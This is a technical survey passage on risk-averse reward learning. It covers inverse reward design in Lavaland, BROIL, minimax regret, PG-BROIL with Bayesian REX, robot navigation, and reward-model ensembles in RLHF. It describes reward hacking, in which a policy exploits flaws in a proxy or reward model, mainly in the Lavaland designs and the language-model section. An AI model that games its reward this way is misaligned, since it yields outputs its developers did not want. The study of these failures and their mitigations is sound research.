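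If the training environment contains no lava, the lava count is zero under every proxy. The lava weight then drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, even if the proxy gives lava a specific weight.

Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second borrows from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Ziebart and colleagues in which the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The agent works out how a robot following the proxy would behave in the training environment, then learns from that behaviour as if it had watched β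 demonstrations of it, with a larger β for a more skilled designer.

An agent that planned with the mean of this posterior might still drive through lava. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged in the AXRP interview that this would be reasonable if unknown terrain were as likely to be a magic carpet as a hazard. Filan pointed out that a prior with heavy but symmetric tails wouldn't make a risk-neutral agent more careful. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be heavy, and defended risk aversion as a way to allow for catastrophes without specifying that tail. Risk aversion is then a substitute for a better prior, which is a weaker justification for it than the person's own attitude to risk.

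### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld they call Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There are four designs:

| Design | What the robot perceives | What goes wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The lava weight had no effect in training |
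| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors, which agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | The reward is a linear regression on samples of grass, dirt and target |
| Classified terrain | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier has to give lava one of these labels |

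In the first two designs, the experimenters drew the proxy at random. In the other two, they wanted it to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They compared a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward with robots that used the proxy to infer a posterior over rewards and planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from it. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

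The robots that treated the proxy as evidence entered lava less often. With raw observations, the pattern was essentially the same as in the first two designs, even though no feature stood for lava. Some reward functions that implicitly penalised lava fitted the evidence as well as the proxy did, so the sample included some of them. Classified terrain was much harder for all the robots, because a map contains several lava cells and the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one of them as the target. The paper shows the share of runs that entered lava as bars, without giving the numbers. The scale runs to 0.4 for the first two designs and to 0.8 for the other two, so even the literal robot avoided lava in more than half of the runs in the easier designs.

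The results show that the whole method helps with this kind of mistake, but not how much of the benefit comes from planning for the worst case. Measuring that would have required a comparison with a robot that inferred the same posterior but planned with its mean. The share of runs in which the robot entered lava also doesn't penalise failing to reach the target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

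### Three reference points

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several versions of the worst-case planner on the side-effects and reward-hacking designs. Among other things, they varied the reference they subtracted from the reward under each sampled weight vector.

If the reference is the initial state, the starting position is worth 0 under every hypothesis, so the robot tries to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. This is sensible for a robot in a park but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

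When training behaviour is the reference, the planner subtracts w · φ̃ from the policy's reward. Behaviour with the same features as in training then scores 0 under every reward hypothesis, so a robot that is unsure of the reward tries to reproduce those features.

The third version compares a trajectory with all the others. For each weight vector w, it subtracts a reference from the trajectory's reward: the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories. The score is then the trajectory's log-probability in Ziebart and colleagues' model. In the example with two actions, the references are about 4.05 and 1.13, which gives A a worst score of −2.13 and B one of −3.05. The agent picks A, as it does when using largest regret. The two methods give similar scores when one trajectory is much better than the rest, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is then close to the largest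 exponent. When many trajectories have similar value, the reference also grows with their number.

Training behaviour worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path that resembled one from training and avoided the new terrain. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. In an environment where nothing resembles the training behaviour, the robot would have no safe default, and standing still might work better.

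### One worst case for the whole run, or one for each step

The same comparison tested how often the adversary may change the reward. For sampled weights w and a trajectory with states s₀, s₁, …, the planner can maximise either

the minimum over w of Σₜ w · φ(sₜ), or

Σₜ of the minimum over w of w · φ(sₜ).

The upper formula scores the whole trajectory under the single reward function that is worst for it. In the lower formula, the adversary picks a reward function separately at each step, which can lower the score but never raise it. Suppose a route crosses a red tile and a blue tile, and the sample contains two reward functions. One gives red −10 and blue 0, and the other gives red 0 and blue −10. The route scores −10 under the upper formula and −20 under the lower one. If a detour scores −15 under both reward functions, only the per-step planner takes it, although neither reward function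 makes crossing the tiles worse than the detour.

Despite this, the per-step version was substantially more reliable in the experiment, and the choice between the two versions made a bigger overall difference than anything else the comparison varied. The likely reason is the limited sample of weights. When the adversary picks one reward function for the whole run, a single sample has to contain a bad value for every dangerous kind of cell. Suppose there are three such kinds, each independently has a bad value in 10% of samples, and the planner draws 50 samples. The chance that each kind has a bad value in at least one sample is about 98%, but the chance that at least one sample has bad values for all three is about 5%.

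The per-step rule is also easy to compute, since it assigns each state its lowest sampled reward and then solves an ordinary planning problem. But it did better here because it compensated for a sample that lacked relevant combinations of rewards. With a sample large enough to include them, the rule would mostly add pessimism about implausible combinations.

### The demonstrator as the reference

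When there are demonstrations, they offer a natural reference. BROIL has a second form, in which Brown and colleagues replace the return with the baseline regret

ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Despite the name, higher is better. The agent usually has only a few recorded runs, so it averages their discounted feature counts to get an estimate μ̂_E and subtracts w · μ̂_E instead. In the linear programme, this changes the constraints on the shortfalls. It also takes a constant off the average, which makes no difference to the policy, so the two forms agree at λ = 1.

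An exact copy of the demonstrator's behaviour scores 0 under every hypothesis. If the agent can copy that behaviour, the best policy scores at least 0 for any λ. This policy may be more or less cautious than the demonstrator, but departing from the demonstrated behaviour improves the score only if the expected gain outweighs the added risk.

This reference can hide losses that the demonstrator also incurred. In the following example, X and Y are policies available to the agent.

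| | Return under hypothesis 1 | Return under hypothesis 2 | Worst baseline regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | −100 | 0 | 90 |
| X | 0 | −95 | 0 | 85 |
| Y | −3 | −10 | −3 | 3 |

At worst, X matches the demonstrator's reward, while Y may fall 3 short of it. The agent therefore prefers X and risks losing 85 more than necessary. If the demonstrator could also have chosen Y, a posterior from competent demonstrations would make hypothesis 2 very unlikely. The danger is greater when the agent has options the demonstrator lacked. For example, a new robot arm might be able to lift something the demonstrator had to drag across the floor.

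### Minimax regret

Comparing the policy with the best one for each hypothesis avoids this problem. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy π under a reward function r as

R(π, r) = max over π′ of ρ(π′, r) − ρ(π, r),

and look for the policy whose largest regret over the set 𝓡 is smallest. The criterion goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. If the policy's largest regret is δ, then no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in 𝓡 is the true one. A maximin policy comes with a guaranteed return instead, but another policy might have done far better under the true reward.

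In the earlier example, the agent can lower its largest regret by choosing randomly between A and B instead of always taking A. If it takes A with probability x, its regret is 3(1 − x) under one hypothesis and 2x under the other. The two are equal at x = 0.6, where the largest regret is 1.2, compared with 2 for always taking A.

Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin, because the adversary chooses both a reward function and the policy to compare with. Regan and Boutilier give each reward an upper and a lower bound, so 𝓡 contains infinitely many reward functions. They start with a short list of pairs, each with a reward function and a rival policy, and find the agent's best policy against that list. They then search for the pair that gives this policy the largest regret, add it to the list and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. Each search is an optimisation with yes-or-no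 variables for the rival's actions, which makes the exact method feasible only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values is much faster, and on random problems the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

They considered letting the adversary choose a new reward function at every step, but rejected this because it would give the adversary too much power. Changing the reward function at every step did work in Lavaland, but they search the whole of 𝓡, so they don't have to make up for a small sample.

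Minimax regret is much easier to compute when the list of hypotheses is finite. The agent solves one planning problem per hypothesis to find the best possible return under it, then solves the maximin linear programme with that best return subtracted from the policy's return under the same hypothesis. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the sampler has already solved these planning problems to compute each hypothesis's likelihood, so little extra computation is needed if the environment is the same.

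In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, a simulated user answered questions about the rewards while the agent updated its policy. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since in one version of the test they depended partly on the criterion being tested.

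A drawback of minimax regret, shared with comparing a trajectory with all the others, is that an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the rest. Suppose the choice between A and B gains a third action, C, with a reward of −10 under the first hypothesis and 5 under the second. The best reward under the second hypothesis rises from 1 to 5. If the agent doesn't randomise, the largest regrets are now 6 for A, 4 for B and 14 for C, so it switches from A to B. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to decide which alternatives are reasonable to compare with. The best conceivable policy under each hypothesis may be a poor standard if no agent could have known which hypothesis was true.

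### The gridworld with red cells

Brown and colleagues compare the two forms of BROIL on their gridworld of white and red cells, using 2,000 posterior samples, α = 0.95 and a single demonstration that stays on white cells. At λ = 0, the policy from the form based on plain returns takes a shortcut through a red cell on the far right, while the policy from the regret form avoids red cells completely. The regret form's policy starts to take shortcuts as λ rises, and at λ = 1 both policies cross red cells.

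The most risk-averse agent crosses the suspicious tiles because white tiles may also carry a penalty. In the earlier room, the short route crosses two white tiles and a red one, while the long route crosses six white tiles, as the demonstration did. The following two hypotheses both have weights of length one, and the returns are calculated without discounting.

| | White −0.70, red −0.71 | White −0.10, red −0.99 | Worst case |
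|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the short route | −2.11 | −1.19 | −2.11 |
| Return of the long route | −4.20 | −0.60 | −4.20 |
| Short route minus demonstration | +2.09 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Long route minus demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For plain returns, the worst case is that every step has a large negative reward and red is hardly worse than white, so the agent takes the short route through red. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes most of that penalty, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The main remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, so the agent takes the long route around it. Like plain returns, minimax regret favors the short route, whose largest regret is 0.59, compared with 2.09 for the long route.

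The plain-return policy also departs from the demonstration in one state where the agent saw what the demonstrator does. Brown and colleagues explain that with β = 10 the posterior allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and that with a much higher β the policy matches all the demonstrator's actions.

They also ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL, the worst-case method of Syed and colleagues. LPAL normally requires the designer to say which features are good. To avoid giving it information that BROIL lacked, they let the weights have either sign and limited the sum of their absolute values to one. The worst case is then minus the largest absolute difference between the agent's feature counts and the demonstrator's, so crossing fewer white cells than the demonstrator counts as a loss, just as crossing more does. LPAL therefore avoids red but acts very randomly,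 and sometimes takes a long time to leave. If the designer had specified that both colours were undesirable, LPAL would have gained nothing by crossing extra white cells.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is also designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts, using the most random policy that does so. This policy sometimes crosses red cells and sometimes moves away from the exit. The method doesn't account for risk, so the crossings result from the randomness rather than from an estimate that red is probably harmless.

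Both forms of BROIL did clearly better than these two methods across the posterior. The plain-return policy had the flattest distribution of returns, and the regret policy had the better tail when Brown and colleagues measured performance against the demonstrator. These scores are weak evidence about which method is safest in practice, because Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 reward functions and the same measures that BROIL optimises. The other methods could at best have matched BROIL on those measures. The differences in behaviour are more informative, since they follow from what each method compares a policy with.

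The regret policy's caution also depends on where the demonstration started. If the demonstrator in the room had started closer to the exit and crossed only two white tiles, the worst baseline regret would be −0.99 for the short route and −2.80 for the long one, so the agent would cross the red tile. Brown and colleagues' formula subtracts the same demonstrated feature counts wherever the agent starts. It would be fairer to compare the policy with a demonstration from a similar starting point, or with an estimate of what the demonstrator would have done from the agent's starting point.

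## Training risk-averse policies in continuous environments

BROIL's linear programme has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it needs a finite list of states. A robot's position and velocity vary continuously, and dividing them into a grid soon produces too many states to be practical. For a robot on a flat floor, two coordinates and two velocities with 100 values each give 100 million states, compared with the 3,600 that took BROIL about two minutes. The programme's constraints on the occupancies also require the transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for many robots. Such a robot can only try actions and observe what happens.

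In 2021 Javed and colleagues removed both requirements by optimising BROIL's objective with a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They call the result PG-BROIL.

### The algorithm

In a policy gradient method, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. The method runs the policy for a while, then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that turned out better than usual more likely. It measures how much better with the advantage Φ, the return after taking an action in a state minus the policy's average return from that state. Because the runs include the states that actions lead to, the method needs neither a list of states nor the transition probabilities.

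PG-BROIL begins each update by running the current policy and recording the runs. It scores the same runs under every reward hypothesis rᵢ, which gives an estimate of the policy's return ρᵢ under each. It then finds the edge of the tail, σ\*, by trying each ρᵢ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Finally, it changes the parameters in the direction

average over runs of Σₜ wₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action taken at step t more likely, and the weight on that change is

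wₜ = Σᵢ P(rᵢ) · Φᵢ,ₜ · [ λ + ((1 − λ)/(1 − α)) · 1(ρᵢ ≤ σ\*) ].

At λ = 1 the bracket equals one for every hypothesis, so wₜ is the advantage under the mean reward and the method is ordinary risk-neutral training. At λ = 0 the bracket is zero outside the tail, so the update favours only actions that help under the hypotheses where the current policy does worst. Those hypotheses can change as the policy improves, so PG-BROIL recomputes the tail at every update.

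The weight wₜ replaces the usual advantage, so existing algorithms can use it. Javed and colleagues mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Using baseline regret instead of plain return affects the update only by changing which hypotheses fall in the tail.

Using several reward hypotheses takes more computation but no more data from the environment, and collecting data is often the bottleneck. With 20 hypotheses and 4,000 recorded steps, an update needs 80,000 reward evaluations instead of 4,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these evaluations take little computation, because the features of each step have to be computed only once.

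### Tests with a known prior

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over rewards directly, to check that the algorithm optimises the intended objective. One test used a version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task described earlier, in which the reward at each step is b times the cart's position. Positions left of the centre are negative, and b has seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. The average of b is −0.4, so moving left gives a positive reward on average but a negative one if b is 0.2. Staying in the centre gives zero reward whatever the value of b. As λ fell, the trained policies had a lower average return but a better CVaR.

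This example also shows a flaw in the weight formula. At α = 0.95 the tail is smaller than the probability of any one hypothesis, so CVaR is just the worst-case return. One unit to the left of centre, the average reward is 0.4 and the worst is −0.2, so the objective favours going left when λ is above 1/3. But the formula multiplies the worst hypothesis by (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.9, instead of 1, so a policy trained with it would go left only when λ is above about 0.59. This happens because the formula counts a hypothesis at the edge of the tail in full, even if only part of its probability belongs there. The error hardly matters with thousands of samples, but with seven it makes the agent noticeably more cautious than λ implies. Scaling down that hypothesis's weight so that the tail weights add up to one would correct it.

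In the second test, a point-like robot steers towards a goal past the grey regions described earlier. With a high λ it cut straight through them, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided them, and with a low λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside them. Training at λ = 0 aims to maximise CVaR alone, but the resulting policy had a lower CVaR, as well as a lower average return, than the one trained at λ = 0.2. The training must therefore have failed to find the optimum.

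Javed and colleagues think this instability near λ = 0 comes from the indicator 1(ρᵢ ≤ σ\*), which switches a hypothesis on or off abruptly when the policy changes slightly. They therefore also tried the entropic risk measure,

−(1/κ) · log Σᵢ P(rᵢ) · exp(−κρᵢ),

where a larger κ means more caution. It shifts weight towards bad hypotheses gradually, but training was about as stable as with CVaR, which suggests that the indicator isn't the whole explanation. The same measure has since appeared in work on language models, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026).

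The third test uses Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target. A red region on the table gives a bonus of 2 per step with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. The region's reward averages 1.4 per step but is −2 in the worst tenth of cases. The arm entered the region in fewer episodes as λ fell.

### A posterior from ranked demonstrations

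To learn from demonstrations, PG-BROIL needs a posterior over rewards. In a video game, the planning problem that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning solves for each reward function can take hours or days. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by using rankings. Their method, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), takes recorded runs and a list of pairs in which one run is better than the other. For a reward hypothesis r, let r(A) be the total reward along run A. The probability that A ranks above B is

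exp(β r(A)) / ( exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)) ),

and β now stands for confidence in the rankings. Suppose A picks up two more pieces of trash than B and the runs are otherwise alike. With β = 1, a hypothesis that values each piece at 0.5 gives A a 73% chance of ranking first, while a hypothesis that values trash at nothing gives it 50%. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives the likelihood, and no planning is involved.

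For tasks with image observations, Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to summarise each image as a short list of features. It then keeps the network fixed and treats the reward as a weighted sum of these features. Testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes. The demonstrations don't have to be good, since a ranking of poor ones still shows what makes one better than another. A person can rank them, or they can be ranked by the order in which a learner produced them as it improved.

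The rankings provide evidence only about features that differ between the runs in a pair. If no run enters a region, the region's reward does not affect the likelihood, just as the proxy in Lavaland provided no evidence about lava.

### Results with learned posteriors

Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX in three tasks. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and avoid the grey area around it. The agent gets three ranked pairs of runs in which one of the researchers steered the robot. In Reacher, the agent gets five ranked pairs of runs in which the arm never enters the uncertain region, but it must then act in settings where this region sometimes lies between the arm and the target. In the Atari game Boxing, it gets three ranked pairs of runs by a barely trained player.

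Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is its risk-averse version. These three methods received only the better run of each pair. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) estimates the single most probable reward from the rankings. In the table, "Bayesian REX" means a policy trained on the mean of the posterior. They define the Boxing score as hits landed minus hits received.

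| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target | Boxing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 1.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 | −0.2 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 | −15.0 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 | 23.9 |

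Unlike the Lavaland experiment, this one includes a policy trained on the mean of the same posterior, so the policies in the last two rows differ only in their risk aversion. PG-BROIL did better on every measure.

In TrashBot, the reward has three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash. The better runs spend more time on white, mostly because they avoid grey. If two runs are equally long, adding the same amount to the weights for white and grey doesn't change which run ranks higher. The rankings therefore show that white is better than grey, but not whether being on white is good in itself. Some of the sampled reward functions give white a positive weight and others a negative one.

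A robot that stays on white does well under the first kind of reward function and badly under the second. The second kind therefore falls in the tail, which PG-BROIL weights more heavily, and the robot can raise its return under those hypotheses only by collecting trash. Under the mean reward, a step on white is worth about as much as a piece of trash, so a robot trained on it earns almost its full reward by staying on white for 100 steps and has little incentive to collect trash as well.

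This explains why training on the mean reward went badly, but not why the mean reward would be the wrong objective. Assuming every step is on either white or grey, PG-BROIL's policy spent 99.9 steps on white and collected 8.4 pieces, compared with 98.8 steps and 1.6 pieces for Bayesian REX. PG-BROIL's policy was therefore better under the mean reward too, so the risk-neutral robot failed to find the best policy for its own objective. A better optimiser might have closed the gap without any risk aversion. Javed and colleagues suspect that PBRL got stuck in a local optimum of this kind.

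The Reacher result is closer to real hedging. The rankings contain no information about the uncertain region, and its weight in the posterior ranges from −1 to 1. The mean was positive, so the risk-neutral arm often entered the region. If the prior was symmetric, the exact mean would be about zero, and the positive value is probably an accident of a small sample. Counting steps in the region as a fault also assumes that caution is right, which the demonstrations don't establish.

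Boxing is the most persuasive of the three because the game has its own score, which neither method used in training. The mean reward put a high weight on landing hits and did not account for the danger of standing close to the opponent. PG-BROIL also favored avoiding the opponent's hits, and it achieved a clearly better game score.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Javed and colleagues report scores on TrashBot and Boxing using the best λ they found. An agent that doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way, so a user should expect lower scores. The best λ also varies widely, from 0.8 in TrashBot to 0.3 in Boxing and 0.15 in Reacher, which gives little guidance for a new task. They found that λ made little difference unless α was above 0.8.

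The PG-BROIL experiments used ten random seeds for TrashBot but only three for Reacher and Boxing. PG-BROIL's Boxing score has a large standard deviation, 13.5, but there is still a clear gap between its score and those of the other methods. In Reacher, the difference in steps at the target, 102.0 against 94.5, is too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of 60 to 70. In a second set of TrashBot runs, reported in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.04 steps in the grey area, more than Bayesian REX did in the table. PG-BROIL's advantage in collecting trash is therefore more reliable than its advantage in avoiding the grey area.

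Javed and colleagues also kept only 20 reward functions from each run of the sampler to represent the posterior. At α = 0.95, the tail therefore consists of a single reward function. With λ = 0.8, that function gets a weight of 0.24 and each of the others gets 0.04, so a different draw could produce a different policy. Bayesian REX is fast, so drawing more samples would have taken little compute. The reward functions had only two or three features, chosen by hand, so the tests don't show how well the method works when the features are learned.

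### Robots

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea on a wheeled robot in a realistic simulation of a village. The demonstrator drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud, and the robot then had to cross an area with mud. Their method considers 64 reward functions, each of which gives three terrains a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. If the posterior over a terrain's weight is close to uniform, the robot uses the lowest weight, and otherwise it uses the posterior mean. Planning with one fixed set of weights saves computation on the robot.

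Ellis and colleagues' robot avoided mud completely in two of three scenarios, while one trained with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning spent 17% and 90% of its time there. In the third, their robot spent 21% or 6% of its time in mud, depending on the prior, compared with 31% for the other robot. However, their robot never used its rule for uncertain terrain. They set the threshold at 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a uniform posterior, and mud reached only 0.98 with one prior and 0.80 with the other, so its weight was the posterior mean in both cases. The robot avoided mud because the allowed weights average −0.5, whereas the comparison method left the weight of unseen terrain at zero. This is evidence for a pessimistic prior rather than for risk aversion. With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, the rule would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and the robot could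 not have distinguished unseen terrain from terrain the demonstrator merely disliked.

Two years later, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) tested a risk-averse planner on a real vehicle. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, they trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human off-road driving. Each network assigns a cost to every cell of a map built from laser scans, and the vehicle plans with the CVaR of the 16 costs in each cell. As with the per-step adversary in Lavaland, the worst case can come from different networks in different cells. The vehicle drove a 1.6 km course of slopes and tall grass near Pittsburgh, with a safety driver ready to take over.

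| Costs used for planning | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle map, nothing learned | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s | 7 |
| Average of the lowest costs (bold) | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s | 4 |
| Mean | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s | 3 |
| Average of the highest costs (cautious) | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s | 4 |

Learning the costs from demonstrations helped, but caution did not reduce the number of interventions. The cautious vehicle went around grass about 25 cm high that the others drove through, so it travelled further and more slowly. The safety driver intervened only when the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or had missed a waypoint, so the count would not reflect wear on the vehicle or near misses with hidden holes. There were also so few interventions that the differences between the three learned settings could be due to chance. Triest and colleagues do not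 settle how to choose the level of caution, but suggest that it should depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preference.

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) addresses the problem that demonstrations contain little information about dangers people avoid. It infers risk from the places people avoid in videos and the detours they take, and combines this with a language model's prior about which objects are dangerous together. Such a prior could give a robot some evidence about how bad an unfamiliar hazard is.

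### Work since 2021

No published work seems to have repeated the PG-BROIL tests with larger posteriors and more seeds. The closest recent results come from Bajgar and colleagues, whose 2026 method QVIRL makes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning practical in larger environments without rankings. It learns a distribution over the optimal Q-values instead of the rewards. Given Q, the reward follows in one step as

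r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

so the method never has to solve a planning problem for a proposed reward. QVIRL handled a lunar landing simulator, highway driving and two Atari games from raw pixels. In these larger tasks, however, Bajgar and colleagues report no risk-averse policies.

They did train risk-averse policies in 100 random gridworlds, where a slower sampler, ValueWalk, provides a nearly exact posterior for comparison. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy, and 100 is the return of the best policy under the true reward. Scores in the last two columns are averages over ValueWalk's posterior, so they can exceed 100.

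| Posterior and objective | Return under true reward | Average over posterior | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the nearly exact posterior, risk aversion lowered average return by 4.4 points and raised tail return by 2.2. With QVIRL's approximation, it lowered average return by 16.8 points and raised tail return by 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean. One likely reason is that it assumes a normal distribution. In a small test where they could check the true reward distributions, many had a longer tail on the bad side, which a normal distribution doesn't capture. A method can therefore be accurate enough for planning with the mean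 but not for planning with CVaR.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks robustness without learning a posterior. It starts from a given reward function and plans for the worst case among rewards near it. For suitable definitions of "near", this amounts to adding a term to the reward, and PPO can then optimise the modified reward in simulated robots and Atari games. One variant also learns a shaping function that puts the reward into a standard form, so harmless potential shaping does not affect the result. The designer still has to decide how far the true reward might be from the given one, because the method does not use demonstrations to set this distance.

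## Uncertain reward models in language model training

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons rather than on demonstrations. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the ones people picked usually score higher. The probability that one reply beats another follows the same formula as in Bayesian REX, with β = 1. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which is the policy here, to maximise

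E[ r(x, y) ] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's replies have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training, and η sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

The penalty is needed because the reward model overrates some replies, and a policy that maximises the reward model's score learns to produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a summarising task. A judge model preferred the policy's summaries to human ones 40.2% of the time with the penalty and 7.2% of the time without it.

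But the penalty also discourages unfamiliar replies that really are better, and it does not correct the reward model. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), both the standard method and direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, treat the fitted reward as exact. They ignore the same kind of uncertainty that arises with demonstrations, since the policy may learn to use a feature that never differed between the two replies in a pair.

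### Combining several reward models

One way to represent the uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and to treat each as a reward hypothesis. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_K from such an ensemble:

| Rule | Combined score |
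|---|---|
| Average | (1/K) Σ rᵢ |
| Minimum | the lowest of the rᵢ |
| Variance penalty | average − c · variance of the rᵢ |

One model that greatly overrates a reply can raise the average a lot, so averaging is not cautious. The minimum doesn't overrate a reply as long as at least one model doesn't. The variance penalty lowers the score when the models' scores differ, and c scales the penalty.

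As in inverse reward design, the reward hypotheses need a common zero, because the comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Here the constant can even differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this can make the minimum score across models meaningless. They add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, call this step crucial and often overlooked, because the constants also inflate the variance across models.

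### An adversary who has to pay

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive the three rules from a single game. Let p be the agent's probabilities for the reward hypotheses, which are 1/K each for an ensemble. An adversary can replace p with any other distribution q to lower a reply's expected score, but must pay the agent τ · KL(q ‖ p) for the change. The reply's cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can force:

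min over q of [ E_q[r] + τ · KL(q ‖ p) ].

In the corresponding game for CVaR, the adversary faces a cap on each weight instead of a price. To solve this one, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and define a distribution q\* that tilts p towards low rewards:

q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / Z.

Solving this for p and substituting it into the KL term gives, for every q,

E_q[r] + τ · KL(q ‖ p) = −τ log Z + τ · KL(q ‖ q\*).

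The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*. The adversary therefore chooses q\*, and the cautious score is

−τ log E_p[ exp(−r/τ) ].

This is the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried in PG-BROIL, with τ in place of 1/κ. When τ is very large, the penalty for changing p is so large that the score approaches the average. When τ is close to zero, the penalty almost disappears. For K equally likely models, Z is at most exp(−r_min/τ) and at least 1/K of that, so the score lies between r_min and r_min + τ log K and approaches r_min as τ shrinks.

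For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation of exp(−r/τ) is exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2τ). This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2τ). For other distributions, this formula is only an approximation, which gets worse as τ falls.

Suppose eight of ten models score a reply 1 and the other two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

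| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Variance shortcut | 0.28 | −2.6 |

At τ = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 65%. The shortcut gives too high a value here because it ignores that the dissenting models score the reply lower than the others do. At τ = 0.1 its value is far too low, since no weighting of the ten models can give an average below −1. Like the penalty on standard deviations, but unlike the exact formula, the shortcut can therefore favour a reply that is worse under every hypothesis, such as one that all ten models score −2.

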